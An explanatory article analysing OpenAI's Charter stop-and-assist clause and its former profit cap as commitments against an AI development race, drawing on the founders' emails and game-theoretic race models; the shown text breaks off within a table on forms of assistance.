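# OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause and profit cap as commitments against an AI race

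## What did OpenAI promise, and why?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most human work better than people can, benefits all of humanity. It made two unusual promises about how it would pursue that mission. In 2018 it pledged that if another careful developer came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that developer and help it. In 2019, when it began to take investors' money, it capped what each investor could earn and assigned everything above the cap to its nonprofit. OpenAI later described both promises as ways to keep its incentives in check. It removed the cap in October 2025, and it is now unclear whether the 2018 pledge still applies.

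### A nonprofit rival to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it "would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The exchange became public years later, after Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, and opens the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

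Google mattered because it owned DeepMind. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, describes DeepMind as the leading AI company of the time and the only major one openly trying to build AGI. The founders objected partly to the profit motive. A company that answers to shareholders has to weigh their returns against everyone else's safety, and Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". They also feared concentrated power. Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By September 2017, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had the same worry about Musk, who wanted control of a planned for-profit arm, and they warned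 him against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

OpenAI opened on 11 December 2015 with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Brockman as chief technology officer and Sutskever as research director. In OpenAI (2015), *Introducing OpenAI*, Brockman and Sutskever promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and announced $1 billion in commitments from Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and others. OpenAI (2024), *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, reports that the lab received much less, with under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

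The wording of that founding post has changed slightly since the launch. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) published a copy that day, which says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now ends the sentence at "as possible". A company can edit a statement of principle on its own website, and the 2018 pledge was also a statement of this kind.

### What OpenAI means by AGI

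The pledge appears in the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018 that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on what a system can do in paid work, not on whether it is conscious or thinks like a human. A system could meet it while still doing some jobs badly, but it would have to do most of them better than humans, not just equally well.

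The draft Charter that Altman sent to Musk on 2 April 2018 used the phrase "economically-valuable creative work" in its definition of AGI. OpenAI dropped "creative" before publication, so on a literal reading the definition also covers work such as driving and plumbing. Five years later it used a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that outthinks people at every desk job but can't do physical work could fit that description and still fail the Charter's. Neither text includes a measurement for deciding whether a system qualifies. This makes the stop-and-assist pledge vague too, since nobody can say how close a rival is to AGI without first deciding what counts as AGI.

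The whole pledge depends on another statement in the Charter, that OpenAI will try to build AGI itself but will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same outcome. Brockman was blunter in a 2019 interview that Hedley and colleagues quote: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

### Why a race is dangerous

Suppose two laboratories are each about a year from AGI, and thorough safety testing would delay either of them by six months. If only one tests, it comes second. A laboratory therefore has a reason to shorten its tests if it expects the winner to collect most of the money, or if it expects its rival to misuse the technology. Each can also guess that the other is reasoning the same way. Both may then release systems that neither would have released if it had been working alone, even if neither is reckless and both would have preferred that everyone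 take the six months.

Distrust makes an AI race worse, and OpenAI began with distrust of DeepMind. Founders who believed that a DeepMind victory would be a disaster had a strong motive to hurry, and by opening a laboratory they added another competitor. In a February 2016 email, Musk warned that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the very best researchers.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's safety work later came under time pressure. Hedley and colleagues cite press reports from 2024 and 2025 that the company rushed safety tests to meet a product release schedule and that its testing had become less thorough. Their letter is advocacy, and a hurried launch can have causes other than a rival. Still, the reports fit OpenAI's warning in the Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

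### The two promises

The 2018 promise, which Hedley and colleagues call the stop-and-assist clause, follows from that worry. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter's example of "close" is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Emails from a few months earlier, in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, show the thinking behind the clause. On 31 January 2018 Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered with a plan for rapid expansion, but in the same email he wrote "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and said that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". He called this a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan for preferring defeat to nuclear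 war. The draft Charter of 2 April contained the clause almost word for word. Musk replied "Sounds fine", and OpenAI published the document that month. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would be insufficient, so OpenAI would compete hard until such a project was close to AGI.

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced the profit cap in *OpenAI LP*, along with a new for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn up to an agreed multiple of their stake, 100 times for the first round of investors, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. A year earlier, on 25 March 2018, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, had reported that Altman was working on an investment for four or five large companies with returns capped at 50 times. The clause and the cap took shape within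 weeks of each other, though for different reasons. In the emails, the cap was a way to raise money, replacing an abandoned plan to sell digital tokens. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI justified the cap as a way to make sure that most of the value the company created would benefit everyone. The argument that a cap would also make the company less reckless became prominent later. In a 2021 interview, which Hedley and colleagues quote, Altman said that OpenAI had been "very nervous" about an incentive for unlimited profit.

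OpenAI connected its investors' money with the clause from the start. In its 2019 announcement, it restated the pledge as a willingness to merge with another organization that shared its values, even if that meant "reduced or zero payouts to investors", to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize. All investors signed papers accepting that the partnership's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

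OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. It wrote that it had tried to build a structure that "aligns our incentives with a good outcome". It said the clause was meant to make it assist others instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development, and the cap was meant to remove any incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The structure also included a governing nonprofit that could override commercial interests and cancel shareholders' equity if safety required it. This is OpenAI's own account of its motives, written four years after it introduced the cap. The private emails support that account well for the clause but only weakly for the cap.

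### Why a charity wanted investors

The reason, in short, was the need for computing power. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, the founders began in early 2017 to estimate how much of it AGI would take, and concluded that it would cost billions of dollars a year. In June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that researchers had learned to join hundreds of processors in a single experiment, so the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later, Sutskever asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would take up to $12 million in equipment. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year after that. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at around $250 million, nearly twice the $130.5 million that OpenAI raised from donors in total.

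Staff were the other large expense. In early 2016 OpenAI offered recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, while one of its researchers had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. Rivals gave much of their pay in stock, which a charity cannot issue, so OpenAI tried offering stakes in Y Combinator's startups instead. It also paid more for the people it wanted most. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, found from tax filings that Sutskever earned more than $1.9 million in 2016. Kahn also noted that many corporate laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and so did not pay market rates for servers.

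Donors were not going to cover this. Musk, the largest donor, left the board in February 2018 after the other founders refused him control. Brockman had told him the month before that there was an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. In a draft of the 2019 announcement, OpenAI admitted that it had not been able to raise enough as a nonprofit and had feared that an ordinary for-profit company "would mean giving up our mission". OpenAI left both admissions out of the published version and wrote only that no existing legal structure struck the right balance.

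So the cap was as much a concession to the race as a restraint on it. OpenAI needed billions because it wanted to keep up with Google, and in the post introducing the cap it also said it would "scale much faster" than planned. Within five months Microsoft had invested $1 billion. Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn that anyone who had believed in the founders' charitable purpose was fooling themselves. The emails suggest that this is too harsh, since the founders argued about safety and control even in private, though they also argued about beating DeepMind.

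### Timeline

- 11 December 2015: OpenAI opens as a nonprofit.
- February 2018: Musk leaves the board.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes the Charter, including the stop-and-assist clause.
- 11 March 2019: OpenAI announces the capped-profit partnership OpenAI LP.
- 22 July 2019: Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment.
- 24 February 2023: OpenAI publishes *Planning for AGI and beyond*.
- November 2023: The nonprofit's board fires Altman, who returns within days after a staff revolt.
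- 27 December 2024: OpenAI proposes to hand control of the business to a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI says that the nonprofit will keep control after all, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- October 2025: After a deal with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI restructures and the profit cap ends.
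- April 2026: OpenAI publishes new principles, in which Euronews (2026) found no mention of stepping aside for another project.
- 18 May 2026: A federal judge dismisses Musk's lawsuit as filed too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).
- 9 September 2026: The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joins the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, as the critics' site *OpenAI Report Card* records.
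- 30 November 2026: In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for shared safety standards and for limits on how far AI outgrows human ability.

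## How could these promises slow a race?

Both promises could affect how much a developer gains by reaching AGI first instead of second. A simple mathematical model shows why that gain matters for safety, and some arithmetic shows how much each promise could change it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

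A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The value of losing, v, is 1 − e. Musk's fear of a DeepMind victory is an example of high enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose one of n teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than watching someone else win. But its own victories become more dangerous, and because it wins one time in n, this lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when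 s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. Safety therefore falls when enmity rises, when more teams join, and when µ is low, which means that cutting corners helps a team more than skill does.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead, Δ, limits how safe it can be. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The two are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader who is 0.1 ahead can have a safety level of at most 0.2.

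The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which µ is 1. It includes a case where each team knows only its own capability. The percentages are chances of disaster in the model, not forecasts.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
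| 3 teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 teams, e = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every column. An extra team makes it more dangerous here, although Armstrong and colleagues found that the effect can reverse when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Their most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

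The model leaves out a lot, since teams choose once, can't respond to each other's restraint, and all dislike each other equally. But it does include enmity, which people can change, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

### Two labs and a choice

A smaller example shows the choice a single lab faces. If the lab works carefully, it wins the race with probability 0.5, and its system is safe with probability 0.9. If it hurries, it wins with probability 0.7, but its system is safe with probability 0.8. Its rival's system is safe with probability 0.9 in either case. As before, the lab values its own safe win at 1, the rival's safe win at v and a disaster at 0.

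- Care is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × v, or 0.45 + 0.45v.
- Haste is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 × v, or 0.56 + 0.27v.

Care is the better choice only if v is above about 0.61, so a lab that values a rival's success half as much as its own (v = 0.5) will still hurry. For that lab, haste is worth 0.695 and care 0.675. By hurrying, it gains 0.02 but raises the overall chance of disaster from 10% to 17%.

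The threshold depends on how much speed the lab can gain by being careless. If carelessness raised its chance of winning only to 0.6, the lab would do better to be careful whenever v was above a third.

It depends even more on what the lab believes about its rival. If the lab thinks the rival's system would be safe with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, care is worth 0.45 + 0.25v and haste 0.56 + 0.15v, so haste is better even at v = 1. A lab with no selfish interest in winning would still hurry, because it would think it was protecting the world from a careless competitor. This is a serious problem for any promise to step aside, since developers can easily persuade themselves that they are the careful ones. The pledge covers only careful projects because stepping aside for a reckless one could make a disaster more likely.

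### How the clause changes the choice

The stop-and-assist clause works partly by declaring that v is high. If OpenAI's mission can succeed through others, a good rival's win is worth nearly as much to OpenAI as its own. In the example, a lab that believed this would choose to be careful. Declaring a belief doesn't make a lab hold it, but it can attract staff who share it and embarrass leaders who abandon it. Whether outsiders should trust such a promise is a separate question.

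The clause also ends the race when one lab is close to winning, which could help even if v is lower than OpenAI claims. Suppose OpenAI has fallen so far behind that it would win with probability 0.1 however fast it worked. If it carries on carefully, the outcome is worth 0.09 + 0.81v to it. If it stops and the leader's system remains safe with probability 0.9, the outcome is worth 0.9v, which is less for any v below 1. Stopping is therefore better for OpenAI only if it makes the leader's system safer. If the leader uses the extra time and OpenAI's help to raise that probability to 0.95, stopping is worth 0.95v, which is better than continuing if v is above about 0.64. If the two labs were level, with an even chance each, v would have to be above 0.9. The clause requires OpenAI to stop when it has the least to lose, so it is an easier promise to keep than an offer to stop at any time.

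In the model with public capabilities, a leader's safety depends on its distance from the next team. If a leader is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.4 ahead of a third lab, with an enmity of 0.5, its safety can rise from 0.2 to 0.8 when OpenAI withdraws. If the third lab is only 0.15 behind, the leader's safety rises to just 0.3. The clause binds one developer, so it helps most when that developer is the only one close behind the leader. Having many labs is also a problem because, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), recent work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed.

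The clause could also lead labs to race to the point at which it takes effect, because OpenAI would then stop competing with the leading lab and start helping it. The requirement that the project be safety-conscious should discourage this, if OpenAI can tell whether the leading lab has been careful or merely fast.

All of this assumes that the race has a finish. In 2023 OpenAI described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and expected progress to continue. If developers compete indefinitely to stay ahead, coming second at one moment is less of a loss, but there is also no obvious point at which stopping would end the race.

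### How the cap changes the choice

The profit cap reduces how much investors can gain from winning. Suppose winning would return 1,000 times what they put in, and the cap limits them to 100 times. Without the cap, 20 extra percentage points of win probability are worth 0.2 × 1,000, or 200 times their stake. With the cap, they are worth 20 times their stake, so the temptation to hurry shrinks by nine-tenths. If winning would return only 80 times the stake, the cap has no effect. The cap therefore weakens the incentive to chase an enormous fortune but doesn't reduce ordinary commercial rivalry.

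A smaller prize doesn't by itself make care the better choice. In the two-lab example, care gives an investor a 45% chance of the prize and haste a 56% chance. If the investor gets nothing when a rival wins and treats a disaster simply as a failure to collect, haste is better whether the prize is 1,000 or, under the cap, 100. The cap can't make investors fear a disaster, but it gives more weight to any fear they already have. If they would also lose an amount K in a disaster, measured in the same units as the prize, haste raises their expected winnings by 11% of the prize but adds 7 percentage points to the risk of losing K. They then prefer care only if K is above about 1,570 without the cap, or about 157 with it.

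If OpenAI wins, the nonprofit receives the 900 above the cap, so the same 20 points of win probability are worth 180 to it. Together with the investors' 20, that makes 200, exactly as before. The cap moves most of the financial incentive to win from investors to a charity, and its effect depends on who makes the decisions and what they want. A board that sincerely counts a rival's safe AGI as a success doesn't need the 900, but one that thinks it would spend the money better than anyone else has a new and respectable reason to win. The cap therefore depends on the clause, or at least on the attitude behind it, to slow a race. It also doesn't limit fame or influence, which motivated some of OpenAI's founders at least as much as money did.

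### Who has to share in the gains?

One objection to the cap is that if profits above it benefit only OpenAI's nonprofit, a rival has no more reason than before to accept defeat. On this view, v can rise only if winners share their gains with losers.

Sharing the prize with rivals works in theory. In the model of *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), the follower receives a share S of the value of a safe success and the leader keeps 1 − S. For a lab that cares only about money, v is S/(1 − S). To reach the 0.61 that makes care worthwhile in the two-lab example, the loser would have to receive about 38% of the prize. At an equal split, being first would bring no extra revenue. Neither of OpenAI's promises offers rivals anything like this. The company's 2019 talk of merging with another organization comes closest, but OpenAI presented that as a sacrifice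 its investors might have to make.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is a useful comparison because it proposes sharing money with the public instead. AI companies would sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became extraordinarily large. OpenAI partly funded the report, and the report's lead author gave an OpenAI email address. In the illustrative version, a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world economic output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. Under the report's projection of $268 trillion in world output in 2060, a company with $5 trillion in profits that year would donate about $488 billion, slightly under a tenth of its profits.

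O'Keefe and colleagues treated OpenAI's profit cap as a variant of their Windfall Clause, but the two differ in ways that matter for a race. The cap takes everything above a multiple of each investor's stake. The Windfall Clause, primarily a plan for distributing wealth, never takes more than half of an additional dollar, because its designers wanted companies to have a reason to keep earning. If a company gives away a tenth of a prize of 1,000, 20 extra percentage points of win probability are still worth 180 to its owners, compared with 20 under a cap of 100. The Windfall Clause would also pay an outside body with a duty to benefit people around the world, while the cap's excess went to OpenAI's own parent.

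Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a pledge to the Armstrong model, which makes it possible to test the objection. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Each firm has a "donation enmity", d, toward the causes that receive the money. At d = 0 a firm values a donation as highly as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it considers the donation no better than a disaster. Firms then behave as if their enmity toward each other were

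e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

Suppose e is 0.5 and the winner gives away 90%. If every firm fully values the donations, effective enmity falls to 0.05. If they value them half as much as their own profits, it falls to about 0.09. If they see no value in them, it stays at 0.5. The objection is therefore too strong, because the money can lower enmity without reaching the loser, provided it goes somewhere the loser cares about. The amount matters too. With a pledge of only a tenth, as in the $5 trillion example, effective enmity stays above 0.45 even if everyone approves of the causes.

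OpenAI's cap only partly fits this result. Bova and colleagues assumed that the pledge takes effect only when every competitor has signed, and that winners and losers think equally well of the recipients. OpenAI capped only its own investors' returns and sent the excess to its own nonprofit. Such a cap can raise v only for OpenAI's rivals. A rival might value an ordinary OpenAI victory at 0.4 but value money in the hands of OpenAI's nonprofit at 0.8. If nine-tenths of the prize goes to the nonprofit, the rival's v rises to 0.76, which is enough to make it choose care. If the rival distrusts the nonprofit as much as the company, its v stays at 0.4. OpenAI's own fear of losing to Google would have fallen only if Google had made a similar promise.

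Bova and colleagues found that firms in a typical two-firm race gain from a shared pledge of the whole prize as long as their donation enmity is below about 0.4. Their formula gives a 23% chance of disaster in that race without a pledge and none with a full one. The more dangerous the race, the more firms gain by joining. O'Keefe and colleagues were less hopeful about waiting, because they expected companies to sign while enormous profits still looked unlikely but lose interest once such profits came into view. The groups disagree because Bova and colleagues included the benefit of avoiding a disaster together, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues mainly weighed the cost of the donation against goodwill and political protection. Even in Bova and colleagues' model, a firm that discovers it is leading would like to weaken an earlier strong pledge, but would still rather keep it than have none.

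O'Keefe and colleagues also worried that investors would move their money to companies that hadn't signed, making a public-spirited company less likely to win. They tentatively proposed paying the donations in non-voting shares, so that a company could still offer new investors a prior claim on its profits. A one-sided profit cap carries the same risk. If it had made OpenAI much poorer than its rivals, it might have slowed the developer that had made the promise rather than those that hadn't.

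### When cooperation lasts

A promise by one company can at best start a pattern of restraint, and others have to join in. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what makes that likely. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They described two companies that can each either develop responsibly ("cooperate") or not ("defect"). A company does better by cooperating when

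p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Here p is the chance that the other company cooperates. A company's payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d (now with a different meaning) if both defect. Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive when companies trust each other more, gain more from cooperating together, lose less by cooperating alone, gain less by defecting alone, and fare worse if both defect.

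Askell and colleagues cited OpenAI's clause as a step a company can take to avoid a race to the bottom between close competitors. In their terms, the clause mainly affects b, the outcome for a company whose own restraint puts it behind. That company loses less if it is content to see a careful rival succeed. The profit cap limits c, the reward for getting ahead by cheating. Neither promise does much to raise p, a company's confidence that its rival will cooperate, unless the rival believes the promise. Askell and colleagues also noted that cooperation is easier when companies meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's behavior. Very rapid progress toward AGI would make the race closer to a single decision, and OpenAI wrote the clause for that situation.

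Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), writing mainly about governments in *Against racing to AGI*, disputed a claim often made by supporters of racing, that it is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argued that racing makes a catastrophe more likely for the winner too, and that winning may not bring lasting dominance. They accepted that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but thought that such certainty was implausible and that one side's conduct affects the other's. If they are right, a credible offer to stop gives the other side less reason to hurry, even before anyone takes it up.

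In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when restraint can last between two firms that care only about profit. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to develop, from a full pause to top speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, g, slower than top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

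The result depends on how large the risk is when both firms race. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level with safety research can't stay level permanently, because either would gain by racing ahead. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing isn't stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between these limits, either pattern can sustain itself. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the risk is 0.9, which falls between the limits of 0.5 and 1. A leader who slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340 per unit of initial profit, against 0.345 for racing immediately. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

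A cap on both firms' profits would act roughly like a lower α, since it reduces the reward for further progress. If α fell to 1.5 in this example and the risk stayed at 0.9, the upper limit would drop to 0.75 and constant racing would no longer be stable. Reducing β, the harm that a rival's progress does, raises the lower limit, so firms need a greater shared danger before they can keep pace with safety research together. Firms that do each other little harm earn more by growing side by side, so they give up more when they slow down. This differs from the Armstrong model, where less enmity always helps, and it suggests that goodwill between developers isn't enough if both can make more money by going faster.

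The two models also seem to give conflicting results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. At moderate levels of risk, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough. The results differ because firms can react to each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Armstrong's. Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to the stop-and-assist clause, because OpenAI can't stop for a rival whose progress it can't see, and a rival can't rely on OpenAI to stop if it can't see what OpenAI is doing. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

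Helping a rival has drawbacks that these models leave out. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* argues that labs rarely cooperate directly because finding a partner and checking each agreement is expensive. It also warns that cooperation can speed up development and so increase the expected damage, unless the labs have to pay for the risk they create. If OpenAI mainly gave a leading project researchers and computing power to build AGI sooner, its help could use up the time that stopping was supposed to provide.

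In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. A planned comparison of different levels of risk did not support the expected difference, and participants' general attitudes to risk didn't explain their choices. Their choices depended instead on how they began, what their opponents did and whether they feared falling behind. The participants were playing a game and didn't have billions of dollars at stake, as executives do, but the result still casts some doubt on the idea that firms will slow down once the danger is great enough. It also gives some support to promises that make second place less frightening. The clause tries to do that directly, while a cap on OpenAI's own investors does little to reassure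 OpenAI about coming second.

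## What does the stop-and-assist clause commit OpenAI to?

Under the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI has to give up competing with another project and help it instead if that project is both "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and "comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI's reason is a fear that the last stage of AGI development will leave no time for proper precautions. The clause leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gives one example of what might trigger the commitment: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

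OpenAI made a firm commitment on loose terms. It did not say in the Charter who would decide whether a project qualifies, how close it is and what help it should get. Those decisions would have fallen to the nonprofit's board. Under the 2019 partnership, only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, and a decision to step aside for a rival would surely have been such a case.

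### How OpenAI came to write it

Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher who later co-founded the rival lab Anthropic, pushed for the clause. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, his notes show that he wanted a "merge and assist" clause, under which OpenAI would donate its resources to a company that came closer to building AGI safely. The published clause is less specific, with no mention of a merger or of how much OpenAI would give.

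Brockman saw OpenAI's refusal to race as a strategic advantage. In his email of 31 January 2018, he listed it under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool". He also told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve AI safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, and described safety work at other institutions as a "fig leaf". Someone who believed this would rarely conclude that OpenAI should stop competing with a rival and assist it.

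Musk approved the draft Charter 51 minutes after Altman sent it, and OpenAI then changed only hyphens and a numeral in the clause. OpenAI wrote in the published version that the Charter reflected two years of work and feedback from many people inside and outside the organization, so any serious argument about the wording probably happened before Musk saw it.

Several people who followed AI safety closely welcomed the Charter that month. One singled out the clause as a sign that the most important developers might cooperate to avoid a race. After years in which OpenAI's goals had seemed dubious or confusing, another thought the principles were reasonable but didn't know whether OpenAI would stick to them.

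### Which projects qualify?

"Value-aligned" can mean two things. In AI research, value alignment usually means making an AI system pursue what people want. But OpenAI's 2019 announcement used the phrase "value-aligned organization", which suggests that OpenAI meant people who shared its aims. A project could meet one definition and not the other. For example, a military laboratory might build a well-controlled system but plan to use it for one country's benefit. OpenAI would presumably decline to assist that laboratory, because elsewhere in the Charter it promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". But the clause refers to a "project", not a "company", so it doesn't rule out government laboratories in principle.

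"Safety-conscious" is just as open to interpretation. Several large developers might qualify if it means sincerely worrying about safety and spending money on it, but perhaps none would if it means being at least as careful as OpenAI believes itself to be.

Outsiders can collect some evidence by reading a lab's safety policies and testing the models it sells. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal analysis of cooperation between AI developers, describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety evaluations on the other's models. They tested only public models, which Felstead counts as a weakness. A project close to AGI would probably keep its most important model private, and an outsider would need to see how the lab handled that one. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported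 that Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access, matching a commitment by Anthropic. Evaluators with that access could judge how careful a lab is, but they couldn't settle whether its values are close enough to OpenAI's.

### How close is close?

Applying the two-year example depends on a forecast. If a project has the same chance of success each year, a better-than-even chance over two years requires an annual chance above about 29%. A forecaster who puts the annual chance at 28% gets a two-year chance of 48%, and one who puts it at 30% gets 51%. No method of forecasting AI progress can reliably tell these apart, yet only the second would oblige OpenAI to stop competing. OpenAI was aware of the general problem. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, made the measurement and forecasting of AI one of three main topics when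 he spoke for OpenAI before a House subcommittee that April.

"Success" is unclear too. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and an 80% chance that the system is safe if it does. Its chance of building AGI is above the 50% threshold, but its chance of building safe AGI is only 48%. Counting only safe AGI as success fits the clause's purpose better, but it would let OpenAI justify continuing to race by citing the danger that its racing helps create.

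OpenAI offered these numbers only as an illustration. It wrote that a "typical" condition "might" be a better-than-even chance, so it could choose a different one. To check OpenAI's decision, an outsider would need the rival's unpublished results, OpenAI's forecasts and some agreement about what counts as AGI.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once raised a similar question. Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recounts. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that OpenAI's board would decide whether it had arrived. The provision appeared to end in April 2026. OpenAI would have gained freedom by declaring that it had AGI, whereas under the Charter it would lose freedom by declaring that a rival was close. Microsoft was a party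 to the contract and could bargain over its terms, but a rival lab has no comparable position under the Charter unless it has signed a private agreement with OpenAI.

### What would stopping and assisting involve?

When OpenAI wrote the clause, competing mostly meant doing research. Even in March 2019, it said it was working only on new technology, "not commercial products". Now that OpenAI has a popular chatbot, "stop competing" could mean training no more powerful models, releasing none, withdrawing existing products, or no longer bidding against the leading lab for chips and researchers. If the concern is a rushed race, stopping the training of new models matters most. OpenAI could keep selling an old chatbot without putting much pressure on a lab that was about to build AGI, although the income would make it easier to start competing again. Outsiders would notice if OpenAI stopped releasing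 models, but they would need access to its computers to know that it had stopped training them.

"Assist" covers an even wider range of actions. Felstead's list of ways labs could work together includes joint safety tests, reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power and jointly built models. The table also lists the larger transfers that the clause could require.

| Form of help | What the leading project would gain | Main difficulty |
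|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and research | Independent checks on its most advanced system | It would have to show that system to a former competitor |
| Staff | Skilled people who know OpenAI's methods | OpenAI can't force employees to move |
| Computing power | Room for more tests, or for faster training | OpenAI can't control which of these the project chooses |
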